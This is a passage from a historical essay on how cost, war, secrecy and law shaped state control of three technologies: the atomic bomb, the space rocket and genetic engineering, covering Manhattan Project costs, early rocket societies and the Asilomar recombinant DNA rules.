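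In July 1941 the British findings reached Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran American war research. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the British report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. That autumn Bush took the matter to Roosevelt, who agreed to expand the work and to confine discussion of policy to six people, none of whom had done the research on fission. They were Roosevelt himself, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, who worked closely with Bush.

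### Where the two billion dollars went

Nobody in this group had agreed to spend $2 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project eventually cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. The breakdown in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* stops at the end of 1945.

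| Part of the project | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium separation) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
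| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

Fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that sustains the explosion, was expensive because very little of it occurs naturally in usable form. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate it using a very small difference in mass and repeat the process many times. Plutonium has to be made in reactors and then extracted from radioactive fuel. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% of the money went on the plants that produced these materials, and that nearly three-quarters of all spending was on building and equipping facilities rather than running them. Most of the money went into a system that could keep producing bombs, and only a small part went into the first three.

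The project also paid for several methods at once because nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge had three kinds of uranium-separation plant, and Hanford used a different method. The heavy-water plants were a backup in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, so the project made little use of the heavy water during the war. The heavy-water plants alone cost more than the MAUD Committee's estimate for an entire separation plant. Arrow's argument about large institutions applies here, since only a very rich patron could fund all the methods and absorb the failures.

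Spending on the bomb averaged about 0.3% of American output a year from 1943 to 1945. The same share of today's GDP over three years would be about $260 billion, while the National Park Service puts the cost at just over $30 billion when adjusted for prices. The bomb was a small part of the American war effort. By Brookings' figures, tanks cost about three times as much, and the project took about 0.6% of all US spending on the war. Almost no private party could have paid for the bomb, but the United States government could pay for it without giving up any other major weapon.

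### The Army takes charge

Army engineers joined the project's planning meetings in March 1942. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the scientific leaders needed the Army's security and its experience in construction. In August the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name, and in September it put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command. Scientists, who had dominated the work until then, now worked in support of a construction programme. Bush and Conant continued to oversee the project from Washington, and large companies built and ran the main plants under contract.

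Although the state controlled the bomb project, elected representatives had little say in it. Stimson discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the project. Wellerstein estimates that about 130,000 people took part, roughly one American in a thousand, but a handful of officials made the important decisions.

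Even J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, could be overruled. After the first test in July 1945, he suggested using the uranium from the bomb meant to be dropped first to make several bombs of another design. Wellerstein reports that Groves refused because he wanted the existing bomb ready as soon as possible.

### What the scientists could still influence in 1945

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some scientists thought the original reason for the bomb had gone. The strongest opposition came from Chicago, where most of the reactor research was finished and people had time to think about what came next. In June a committee of seven, including Szilard, sent the government a report on the bomb's political consequences. Its chairman was James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate who had left Germany after the Nazis took power. The Franck Report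 argued that secrecy would preserve an American monopoly for a few years at most and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, in front of observers from other countries.

Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. The government's advisers were already considering a demonstration, and they asked four senior project scientists for an opinion: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the four replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials still consulted some scientists, but they chose which ones, and the scientists disagreed with one another.

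Szilard then tried to reach President Truman, who had taken office when Roosevelt died in April. The 70 signers of his 17 July petition asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed surrender terms and refused them. Teller considered circulating the petition at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. The Nuclear Museum reports that the petition gained little support outside Chicago and Oak Ridge, and that Groves, who had long disliked Szilard, made every effort to keep it from the president. The petition moved slowly through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

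In 1939 Szilard had needed Einstein's name to reach President Roosevelt. In 1945 he and 69 co-signers petitioned President Truman, but the petition did not reach him because it had to pass through the Manhattan Project, whose plans it opposed. Szilard also had no independent means of delaying the bomb, since the government owned the plants, the material and the weapons.

### The 1946 Act

The scientists had more success after the war, when secrecy loosened and they could speak in public. Many campaigned against a bill that they thought would leave the military too much power. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed on 1 August. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members appointed by the president. The Army handed its atomic operations over to the commission on 1 January 1947.

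However, the scientists had changed only which part of the state was in control. The Act made the government the sole owner of fissile material and, with minor exceptions, of the plants that produced it. It banned patents on atomic weapons and restricted information about them, even if private researchers discovered it themselves. The project had already prepared for public ownership of its inventions, and Wellerstein found that by the beginning of 1947 its patent officers had catalogued 5,600 of them and approved some 2,100 patent applications. The government thus had a claim on the whole atomic industry from the start, whereas in aviation the Wrights' patent had given two private inventors such a claim until the government intervened in 1917.

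The Act also makes the later American record much less useful as evidence about the effect of cost, because after 1946 no private group could legally have built a bomb, whether it cost $2 billion or $2 million.

### Germany's small programme

Germany had a head start. Its scientists had discovered fission, and in April 1939 physicists and chemists alerted the government to its possible uses in two letters. By the spring of 1940, according to reports that reached Washington, a large part of a leading research institute in Berlin was working on uranium. The state supported the research throughout the war, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war's outcome and stopped directing the work.

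Wellerstein argues that German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, although they were wrong on several points. He considers it decisive that Germany never came close to an industrial production programme. Physicists there could continue laboratory experiments, but no private group could build the plants that the state had declined to pay for.

The comparison partly supports the claim about cost, since nobody built the bomb without a state willing to pay for it. But the German state had authority over its country's research even though that work was cheap by American standards. High cost may explain why only a state could finish a bomb, while war was enough to bring even inexpensive research under official direction.

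### Separating cost from war, secrecy and scarcity

The bomb is the strongest historical case for the view that high cost leads to state control. In 1942, almost no one but a state could have paid for it. For comparison, Smyth reports that by November 1941 the government had approved several million dollars for the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, many times the budget for uranium. The same war research organisation paid for both projects, and both were secret. But the university ran the radar laboratory until the end of the war, while the Army took over the uranium project just as construction of its enormous factories was about to begin. This suggests that the cost and difficulty of construction affected which institution took charge, although the state paid in both cases.

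There is also evidence for the other explanations. The refugees lost their committee seats because of secrecy and suspicion of foreigners, before the project was expensive. Uranium was scarce, with by far the largest sources identified by the MAUD Committee in Canada and the Belgian Congo, and a private buyer would have had to compete with governments for it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) considers whether AI could follow the nuclear model of governance. It treats the need for substantial resources as a separate condition for that model from the existence of physical assets that governments can monitor. Governments were also the only lawful customers for an atomic bomb, so an investor would have had little reason to develop one even if it had been cheap.

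Britain's peacetime decisions offer a little evidence about why states controlled atomic research. In November 1945 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament that a new atomic research station at Harwell would initially cost about £1 million (Hansard 1945), or roughly $4 million. A large company could have afforded that, yet the state built and ran the station. The military value of atomic research was well known by then, and it explains state ownership better than the cost does.

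Civilian nuclear power shows what happened when the law changed but the cost stayed high. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and electricity companies began building them with government help. The earlier ban had therefore kept out at least some firms that could pay. This does not show that private firms would have developed the bomb, because a bomb, unlike a power station, has no paying customers.

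Better evidence would come from secret wartime projects that differed greatly in cost but had similar military value and used ordinary materials. If governments took charge of the cheap ones as firmly as the expensive ones, cost would explain little. Bombs have since become easier to build while governments have continued to guard fissile material, which provides another test. Poorer states such as North Korea have built them, but no private group is yet known to have done so, as one would expect if control of the material matters more than money. These later programmes copied an existing weapon, however, so they are only indirect evidence about who could have developed the first one.

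## The space rocket: enthusiasts who needed military money, 1903–1972

The first people to work seriously on reaching space by rocket had little money, and no institution shared their aim. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in provincial Russia, published a paper on exploring space with rockets in 1903. Robert Goddard, a physicist in Massachusetts, independently developed similar theory and published it in 1919. Hermann Oberth, a German speaker from Transylvania, published a book on the subject in 1923. By the time rockets carried men to the Moon in 1969, governments had spent more on them than the atomic bomb had cost.

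These pioneers had unusual motives. Since he was 17, Goddard had wanted to build a machine that could reach Mars. In 1918 he wrote an essay about moving the human race to planets of other stars once the Sun cooled. American Heritage's *God Pity A One-Dream Man* (2025) describes how he hid it in a friend's safe, in an envelope labelled as formulas for silvering mirrors. He was a professor with a doctorate, so only his aims made him an outsider.

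Other enthusiasts thought that space travel would bring peace. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, traces this belief through decades of fiction and technical writing. Some argued that spaceflight would cost so much that even the richest countries would have to pool their resources. Spaceflight was expensive, but the countries that paid for it were competing with each other.

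### Goddard and his donors

On 16 March 1926 Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. It rose 41 feet and flew for two and a half seconds. Small grants, mostly from the Smithsonian Institution, had paid for the work. A louder test in 1929 brought reporters, and their stories attracted the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who persuaded the mining magnate Daniel Guggenheim to help. In 1930 Guggenheim wrote Goddard a cheque for $25,000, the first instalment of a proposed $100,000, and Goddard moved his workshop to New Mexico.

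*American Heritage* puts Goddard's grants from 1917 to 1941 at $209,940, more than any other American scientist received for a single project before the Second World War. *The Long Space Age* (MacDonald, 2018) lists his private funding year by year, for a total of $217,190. The Guggenheim family and its foundation provided almost nine-tenths of that. The armed services gave Goddard only $25,000 during the First World War, but in 1942 and 1943 they paid him $204,867, nearly as much as private donors had given in 24 years.

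As a share of national output, Goddard's private funding was equivalent to $47 million in 2015. The American economy has since grown by about two-thirds, so the figure today would be nearly $80 million, slightly more than the Army's grant to Langley. Goddard was much better funded than the Wrights, even allowing for the length of his work, but he never sent a rocket above 9,000 feet.

### The rocket societies

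The amateur societies had far less money. About ten people founded the German Rocket Society in July 1927 in a tavern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. According to *Prelude to the Space Age* (Winter, 1983), the local court at first refused to register the society's name because the word "space-travel" did not exist in German. The society hoped to raise 200,000 marks for a spacecraft. It attracted more than 1,000 members, but its steadiest income for experiments was 500 marks a month, about $120, from Hugo Hückel, a hat manufacturer who also owned an aluminium factory.

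The society made up for some of this with free labour and barter. In 1930 Rudolf Nebel, a salesman with an engineering degree, helped it lease an abandoned army site in Berlin at a nominal rent. Unemployed craftsmen lived there free and worked on rockets to keep up their skills. Nebel once talked a company into donating far more welding wire than the group could use, then traded it for a welder's labour. One simple rocket cost about $8. By May 1932 the group had made 87 flights and more than 270 ground tests of engines, and its best rockets had climbed about 1.5 kilometres.

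The Depression then ended Hückel's support, and Nebel found a new patron in Franz Mengering, an engineer from Magdeburg. Mengering believed that people live on the inside of a hollow sphere, and he wanted to prove it by firing a rocket across to the other side. City officials, who expected the launch to attract tourists, helped arrange 25,000 marks for a rocket that would carry a man. Several of the society's engineers joined because it was paid work on rockets. They managed only an unmanned version, which flew almost horizontally and landed on its belly about 1,000 feet away. Nebel received 3,200 marks, and the quarrel over the project helped break up the society at the end of 1933.

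Science-fiction writers founded the American Interplanetary Society in New York in 1930. Four years later it became the American Rocket Society to reduce public ridicule (Michaud, 1986, *Reaching for the High Frontier*). Some of its members developed a cooled liquid-fuel engine and formed the company Reaction Motors to build it. In Britain, the law stopped outsiders before cost did. An old law on fireworks prohibited private rocketry, so the British Interplanetary Society, founded in Liverpool in 1933, could design spaceships but not test rockets.

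Soviet enthusiasts depended on the state from early on. The Gas Dynamics Laboratory in Leningrad, which began work on liquid-fuel engines in 1929, belonged to the Red Army. Another group formed in Moscow in 1931 under a paramilitary society that promoted aviation and civil defence. Its members joked that the group's initials stood for engineers working for nothing, and it relied heavily on the goodwill of Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's head of ordnance. Sergei Korolev, who later designed Soviet space rockets, learned rocketry as a leader of this group.

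### Why space was beyond their means

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper contains the equation that explains much of the difficulty. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the rocket weighs M with full tanks and m when they are empty, and nothing else slows it down, the speed it gains is

v = u × ln(M/m).

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres a second must weigh 7.4 times as much full as empty to reach 5 kilometres a second, and about 55 times as much to reach 10. Staying in orbit near the Earth takes almost 8 kilometres a second, and the rocket needs more to overcome air resistance and gravity. Better fuels raise the exhaust speed, and a rocket built in stages can drop its empty tanks on the way, but both make the machine more complicated.

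A rocket for space needs very light tanks, an engine that does not melt, pumps that can feed it and a guidance system that keeps the rocket upright. Goddard worked on all of these at once with a few machinists. Engineers could test an engine cheaply by fixing it to a stand, but they had to fly the whole rocket to learn how it behaved. Goddard attempted 48 flights in 11 years, whereas the Wrights had made nearly 1,000 glides in two months.

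The rocket societies could afford to show that liquid-fuel rockets flew, but not to build one big enough for spaceflight. A large rocket that the German society built in 1932 weighed about 20 kilograms with its fuel and produced about 60 kilograms of thrust. The V-2, the German missile that first reached the edge of space ten years later, weighed 12,800 kilograms and had about 450 times the thrust, but even it was far too slow to reach orbit.

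Goddard's isolation limited what he could achieve with his money. The Wrights had learned much of what they needed from published work, but Goddard published very little after 1919 and kept his results in patents and private reports. When Harry Guggenheim, Daniel's son, urged him in 1938 to work with a group at the California Institute of Technology, Goddard replied that cooperation would take too much time and money. Winter concludes that Goddard had very little influence on the technical work of others. More money might have sent his rockets higher, but his rivals also had larger teams that could divide up the problems.

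### The German Army's terms

The German Army was already interested in rockets when it met the enthusiasts. Karl Becker, an artillery officer and engineer, had contributed to a 1926 ballistics textbook that discussed Goddard's and Oberth's work. In 1929, after rocket-powered cars had been widely reported in the newspapers, he ordered a survey of rocketry. The Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's weapons after the First World War, did not mention rockets, which added to their appeal. In December 1930 the Army set aside the equivalent of $50,000 for a year's work. Becker told Captain Walter Dornberger to develop a liquid-fuel rocket that would carry more than any artillery shell and travel farther than any gun could fire.

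In the spring of 1932 Becker, Dornberger and a colleague visited the Berlin launch site in civilian clothes. They wanted measurements of thrust and fuel consumption, which the society could not properly supply. Dornberger later wrote that they had no interest in routes to Venus or in heating the cabin of a Mars ship. The Army agreed to pay 1,360 marks for a successful demonstration, but the rocket rose about 100 feet, turned sideways and crashed in a forest.

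Becker was still willing to pay for serious development, but only in secret and on Army premises. Nebel refused, but Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student who had joined the society two years earlier, accepted. The Army also paid for his doctorate. He later said that the Berlin site could never have supported the experiments that space travel required, and that the Army had seemed the only practical source of money.

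The German Army's first budget was only about twice what Guggenheim was giving Goddard each year, but the two patrons responded very differently to success. According to MacDonald, a German test flight of 1.7 kilometres in 1934 led to massive military funding and a new research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, while Goddard's backers responded to a flight of 2.3 kilometres by encouraging him to go higher on the same budget.

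The Nazi government also banned private rocket work. Albert Pullenberg, a young man in Hanover who made fuel tanks from large curtain rods, continued until 1937 despite a warning from the Gestapo, and joined the staff at Peenemünde two years later. An amateur could afford to build his rockets, so it was the law that excluded private developers, as it was in American atomic research after 1946.

### A social movement on a "military detour"

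The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge has made the best-known case that the outsiders, rather than their patrons, started the space age. In *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), he summarises his 1976 book as arguing that a social movement was largely responsible for the early development of space technology, and that its motives went beyond ordinary commercial, military or scientific ones. In his account, von Braun and Korolev then took the movement on a "military detour", winning the support of the German and Russian governments by offering them weapons, while their own goal remained space travel.

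Bainbridge distinguishes four levels of social coordination and applies them to the history of spaceflight. In parallel behaviour, people do similar things for similar reasons without influencing one another, as Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and the young Oberth did. In collective behaviour, they influence one another informally, as rocket enthusiasts did once they began to read each other's publications and make contact. A social movement has some formal organisation, which the rocket societies provided. A societal institution, such as a government, may then absorb the movement, as happened when states created space programmes. Bainbridge adds that bureaucracy usually then replaces enthusiasm.

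Two histories, Walter McDougall's *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985) and Michael Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), give states a larger role. Bainbridge says such work puts more weight on what the German military needed from rockets and on the Soviet Union's technocratic outlook. The dates support this view. The German Army had a budget and a specification for a long-range rocket almost two years before it hired von Braun. The Soviet groups hardly took a detour, since the Red Army supported liquid-fuel research from the start. But some Soviet engineers pursued their own aims within this army-backed work. Valentin Glushko, who ran the liquid-fuel work in Leningrad, also tested an electric engine with so little thrust that it could only have been useful in space.

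Bainbridge replies that these historians concentrate on later phases and that the movement was crucial at the beginning. He accepts that how long its influence lasted is debatable. His reply is persuasive about where the ideas came from, because Becker's textbook drew on the pioneers and public excitement about rockets prompted his survey. It is less persuasive about control, because in the later phases governments spent nearly all the money and decided what the rockets would carry.

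In the United States, enthusiasts could do little without a patron who needed their rocket. Goddard sought military contracts for much of his career. After the First World War he proposed rockets for delivering chemical weapons, which MacDonald calls a "Faustian bargain" in a passage quoted in The Space Review's *The Long Space Age*. But American forces did not need long-range rockets during the Second World War, as Goddard acknowledged in 1944, and they gave him minor work on assisted take-off for aircraft.

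It is harder to say whether military need would have been enough without the enthusiasts, because Germany and the Soviet Union both had enthusiasts to hire. McDougall, whom Michaud quotes, observed that reaching orbit required such a large investment for such uncertain returns that the decision to attempt it needs explaining. Michaud's own explanation is that dedicated advocates promoted the rocket, but governments paid for it only when it served military needs or international rivalry.

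### The V-2 and what Germany got for it

The V-2 first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, reaching a height of nearly 60 miles. The German rocket programme cost almost as much as the Manhattan Project, according to American Heritage, which would put it at nearly $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the article gives no breakdown and converting wartime marks into dollars is uncertain. The total also covers far more than developing a single rocket that could reach space, because the Army wanted missiles in large numbers.

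This money bought the Army a weapon that could carry about a ton of explosive 200 miles. American Heritage judges it remarkably ineffective, since conventional explosives could not do enough damage to justify the expense. Concentration-camp prisoners built many of the missiles, and thousands of these prisoners died.

The enthusiasts got the large liquid-fuel rocket that the societies could not afford. After the 1942 flight Dornberger, who had once had no interest in travel to Venus, told his staff that it opened an era of space travel, but that their urgent task was to perfect the weapon. In 1949 a small rocket launched from the top of a captured V-2 reached an altitude of about 250 miles. By then von Braun and many of his colleagues were working for the United States Army, which had them develop another missile, the Redstone.

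### What the Moon landing cost and left behind

By the mid-1950s the enthusiasts had roughly agreed on a plan for sending people into space. It began with a reusable craft, if possible, and a station orbiting the Earth. Ships assembled at the station would then go to the Moon, where people would build a base, and later to Mars, where they would settle. Michaud reports that the plan had no political support in the United States, where many people thought it a waste of money.

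The Soviet Union changed this on 4 October 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a military missile. The next year the United States created a civilian space agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Few early enthusiasts had imagined such an agency, since many expected private ventures to lead. After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space race that the United States could win. In May he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

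MacDonald explains the decision as signalling, in which one party takes a costly action to give others credible information about itself. A Moon landing would show uncommitted countries what American technology and organisation could do, and the expense made that evidence hard to fake. Kennedy was not particularly enthusiastic about space exploration. Within weeks of announcing the race, he proposed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that their countries go to the Moon together, and he repeated the offer in 1963. He was prepared to use the programme to signal peace instead of American leadership, though Congress resisted the change.

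Apollo, the programme that carried out the landings, cost $25 billion in 1969 dollars. MacDonald calculates that the same share of economic output in 2015 would be $440 billion. The same share of today's output would be more than $700 billion, compared with about $260 billion for the atomic bomb. Adjusting for production workers' wages instead gives $205 billion in 2015 dollars. At its peak in 1965, NASA employed more than 400,000 people, directly or through contractors.

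The race also changed the enthusiasts' plan. To save time, NASA sent astronauts to the Moon without first building a station in Earth orbit. A small craft separated from the main ship near the Moon, landed, and then rejoined the ship for the trip home. This method helped the United States win the race, but it left no station or other permanent foundation for further travel.

The United States and the Soviet Union both got missiles. The Soviet Union also gained prestige from launching the first satellite and putting the first man in orbit, and the United States from landing people on the Moon first. The enthusiasts got satellites, human spaceflight and the Moon landing, but no base or settlement. Congress started to reduce support for human spaceflight in 1965, and NASA flew its last Moon mission in 1972. In 1973, only 7.8% of Americans wanted the government to spend more on space, and 61.4%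 wanted it to spend less, according to survey results that Bainbridge reports.

In 2002, when nobody had left low Earth orbit for thirty years, Bainbridge argued that ordinary institutions had little reason to go farther. Satellites near the Earth were useful for communications, science and defence, but he saw no way to make settlements on other planets profitable. He therefore hoped for a new social movement, and proposed that people record their personalities in a database so that later generations could revive them on other worlds. Enthusiasts with plans this ambitious were unlikely to find an army or company to pay for them.

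### Could private donors have paid?

Private donors as well as states have paid for exploring space, if its history begins with telescopes, as MacDonald's does. President John Quincy Adams proposed a national observatory in 1825, but Congress strongly opposed it. Local subscribers and later very rich donors paid for most observatories. Between 1820 and 1940, private sources supplied 96.6% of the money for 40 American observatories and related endowments, with spending measured as a share of national output.

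The table compares some of these projects with Goddard's work and with Apollo. The restated amounts are in 2015 dollars and come from MacDonald.

| Project | Main source of money | Cost at the time | Share-of-GDP cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lick Observatory, 1876 | James Lick | $700,000 | $1.51 billion |
| Mount Wilson Observatory, 1910 | Carnegie Institution | $1.45 million | $775 million |
| Palomar Observatory, 1928 | Rockefeller Foundation | $6.55 million | $1.2 billion |
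| Goddard's private funding, 1917–1941 | Guggenheim family and foundation | $217,190 | $47 million |
| Apollo | United States government | $25 billion | $440 billion |

James Lick, the richest man in California, left 17.5% of his estate for the world's largest telescope, on condition that he be buried under it. One person with private motives could therefore pay for a project that would now cost more than a billion dollars. Palomar is a closer comparison with Goddard's work, because the Rockefeller Foundation funded it in the same period. Palomar received about 30 times as much as Goddard got from all his private donors. American philanthropists could have funded a much larger rocket programme, but they preferred telescopes.

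Private patrons had good reasons to fund observatories rather than rockets. Telescopes already worked, and a larger one would almost certainly reveal more than a smaller one, while a rocket might blow up or fail to reach space. Arrow expected this kind of uncertainty to discourage private patrons. An observatory was also a respectable building that could carry a donor's name. The Space Review notes that some towns wanted one mainly as proof that they had come of age, and cared less about paying the scientists who would use it.

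Private funding did not always give the scientists control either. At the Dudley Observatory in Albany, local backers built the observatory before consulting scientists, and the two sides then disagreed over which instrument to choose. The dispute became so bitter that two of the scientists barricaded themselves inside.

The method of restating costs makes the early observatories look especially expensive. The American economy was small in the 19th century, so even Yale's $1,200 telescope of 1828 becomes a $24 million project. If costs are restated using production workers' pay instead, Lick's falls from $1.51 billion to $188 million.

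The observatories also cost far less than human spaceflight. Adjusted as a share of output, all 40 together come to about $9.7 billion, or about 2% of Apollo. Salter (2017) reviewed MacDonald's book favourably but found Goddard perhaps the hardest part to reconcile with its argument for private initiative, because so much of his money came from the military. MacDonald himself accepts that the United States could send probes and people into space only when public money became available, in amounts at least ten to a hundred times larger than private funding.

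Spending on telescopes is therefore a fair guide to how much rich donors could spend on curiosity and prestige, but it does not show whether they could have developed the space rocket. The costs of Apollo and the V-2 do not settle that question either, because Apollo was a race to the Moon and the V-2 was a weapon for mass production. An unhurried private programme aimed only at putting a small satellite into orbit would have cost far less than Apollo, though probably far more than Goddard ever received. Nobody tried one before state programmes had done most of the basic engineering, which private companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin could later build on.

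## Genetic engineering: cheap methods held by credentialed scientists, 1973–2026

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, needed no factory or scarce material, so a well-equipped biology laboratory could adopt it on an ordinary research grant. Leading scientists and the public agency that funded them wrote the first rules, even though the low cost might have let outsiders set the technique's course.

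### The pause and the meeting at Asilomar

Biologists worried early on that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer in people. Many leading researchers stopped their experiments and asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice. In 1974 a small committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, called for a voluntary worldwide pause on certain kinds of experiment. Vermeer cites Berg's later claim that university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. Berg had led the call for it, so he was not a neutral witness, but no breach is well known.

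The committee had also asked for an international meeting. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that it took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 140 people came, including five Soviet scientists and some lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that research should resume under restrictions. The main safeguard was containment, which combined physical barriers in the laboratory with organisms unlikely to survive outside it.

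The five organisers were all established scientists. Their posts, listed by the National Research Council, included professorships at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a position at Britain's Medical Research Council. They also acted very early, when the technique still had no practical application, as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged. No company or army therefore had a product to defend.

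### How a funder made the rules stick

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, turned the agreement into written guidelines. NIH (1976) applied them from 23 June of that year to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. The guidelines set the level of containment required for each type of experiment. A national advisory committee and a local committee at each university oversaw the work.

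These were guidelines rather than regulations, but researchers who ignored them could lose their funding. According to University of Oregon training material on the present version, if an institution receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all such research there must comply, even projects that the NIH does not fund. A breach in privately funded work may therefore lead the NIH to suspend or end funding.

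The price of a single experiment is therefore a poor guide to who could control the technique. If a university with $20 million in NIH grants lets a $20,000 experiment go ahead against the rules, it risks losing a thousand times what the experiment costs. The NIH funded most of this research, and controlling that large, continuing budget let it control even cheap experiments.

This arrangement did not cover private companies. Congress considered extending the guidelines to them but passed no law, although some states and towns made their own rules. Johnson reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and that most industries decided to comply voluntarily. Many of the people in the new companies came from the same universities. Boyer founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in 1976, and the company later produced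 insulin, the first major recombinant medicine.

### Who chose the questions

The scientists at Asilomar also set the agenda. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that they narrowed it to the risks they knew best, above all accidental escape from a laboratory. The organisers explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity. The participants hardly touched on ecology and did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. The people who wrote the recommendations stood to gain most from permissive ones. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

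At least one participant agrees that the organisers narrowed the agenda but defends their decision. He was one of four non-scientists at the meeting, and he brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later. In an essay excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he recalls that they agreed the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers deliberately kept to safety. A wider agenda might have produced no agreement, and the pause could not have lasted indefinitely. Even on this account, however, a small group of specialists chose the agenda.

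Their influence had limits. The Asilomar meeting did not consider the deliberate release of altered organisms, and when companies began selling genetically modified crops, disputes over the questions it had left out led to boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy as its model of scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules.

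### The genome project and Celera

The NIH soon faced a private rival in a much more expensive project. From 1990 to 2003, the NIH and the US Department of Energy, with partners abroad, led the Human Genome Project, an effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. It cost about $3 billion. In 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH biologist, announced that a new company, later named Celera, would do the same work in three years for about $300 million. Perkin-Elmer, which made the sequencing machines, backed him. The same share of economic output today would be roughly $10 billion for the public project and about $1 billion for Celera.

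The tenfold difference overstates Celera's efficiency. The public budget also covered genetic maps, better instruments and the DNA of other species. The NIH's genome institute later estimated that the first draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide, roughly the same as Celera's planned budget. Celera also combined its own results with the public project's data, which were free to download.

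The public laboratories divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then sequenced each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, sequenced the fragments and used computers to work out how they fitted together. Its method was faster but could misplace stretches of DNA that repeat many times. Biologists later used versions of Celera's method for most new genomes.

The public project had more influence over access. In 1996 its laboratories had agreed to release new sequence within 24 hours. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent some genes. Competition from Celera led the public project to bring forward its draft, and the two announced their drafts together in June 2000. Because much of the same data was already free, Celera had less to sell, and in 2005 it ended the subscriptions and released its human data. The public funders also paid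 for research on the ethics of the work. James Watson, the project's first director, set this money aside, which Issues in Science and Technology describes as a way of defending the science against its critics.

Celera shows that a second developer could enter the field when the cost was a few hundred million dollars. But Venter already had a scientific reputation, and the firm backing him supplied much of the industry.

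### Cheaper reading and cheaper editing

The genome institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 twenty years later. These are the costs of using sequencing, not of developing it, but their fall made later inventions cheaper to develop because anyone trying to edit a genome could afford to check the result.

Gene editing became much easier after 2012, when researchers described CRISPR-Cas9, a system that can cut DNA at a chosen place. Earlier methods required a new protein for each target, which could cost thousands of dollars. With CRISPR, researchers mainly had to change a short guide molecule, and the materials for a simple experiment could cost less than $100. Universities still owned the key patents. By 2015 the University of California, Berkeley, and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts were fighting over them, with perhaps a billion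 dollars in royalties at stake.

Editing human embryos was the most controversial use, because any children born from them could pass the changes on. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise Asilomar, joined other prominent biologists in proposing a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes. This time the voluntary pause failed within four years.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

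In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that he said he had edited to resist HIV. He had good scientific credentials. He had trained in the United States and held a post at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. But he entered the field as an outsider in his mandate and motives. He was on unpaid leave, had founded his own sequencing company and was pursuing an aim that almost no institution would openly support.

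He had several sources of money. He told a conference in Hong Kong that he had paid the patients' medical costs himself and that university start-up funds had covered some of the sequencing. Chinese investigators reported in January 2019 that he had raised the money on his own and deliberately avoided supervision. Journalists later found study documents that named public funders, and the government had an obvious reason to deny a connection. Even if some public money reached the project, nobody has shown that a public funder knowingly approved the pregnancies.

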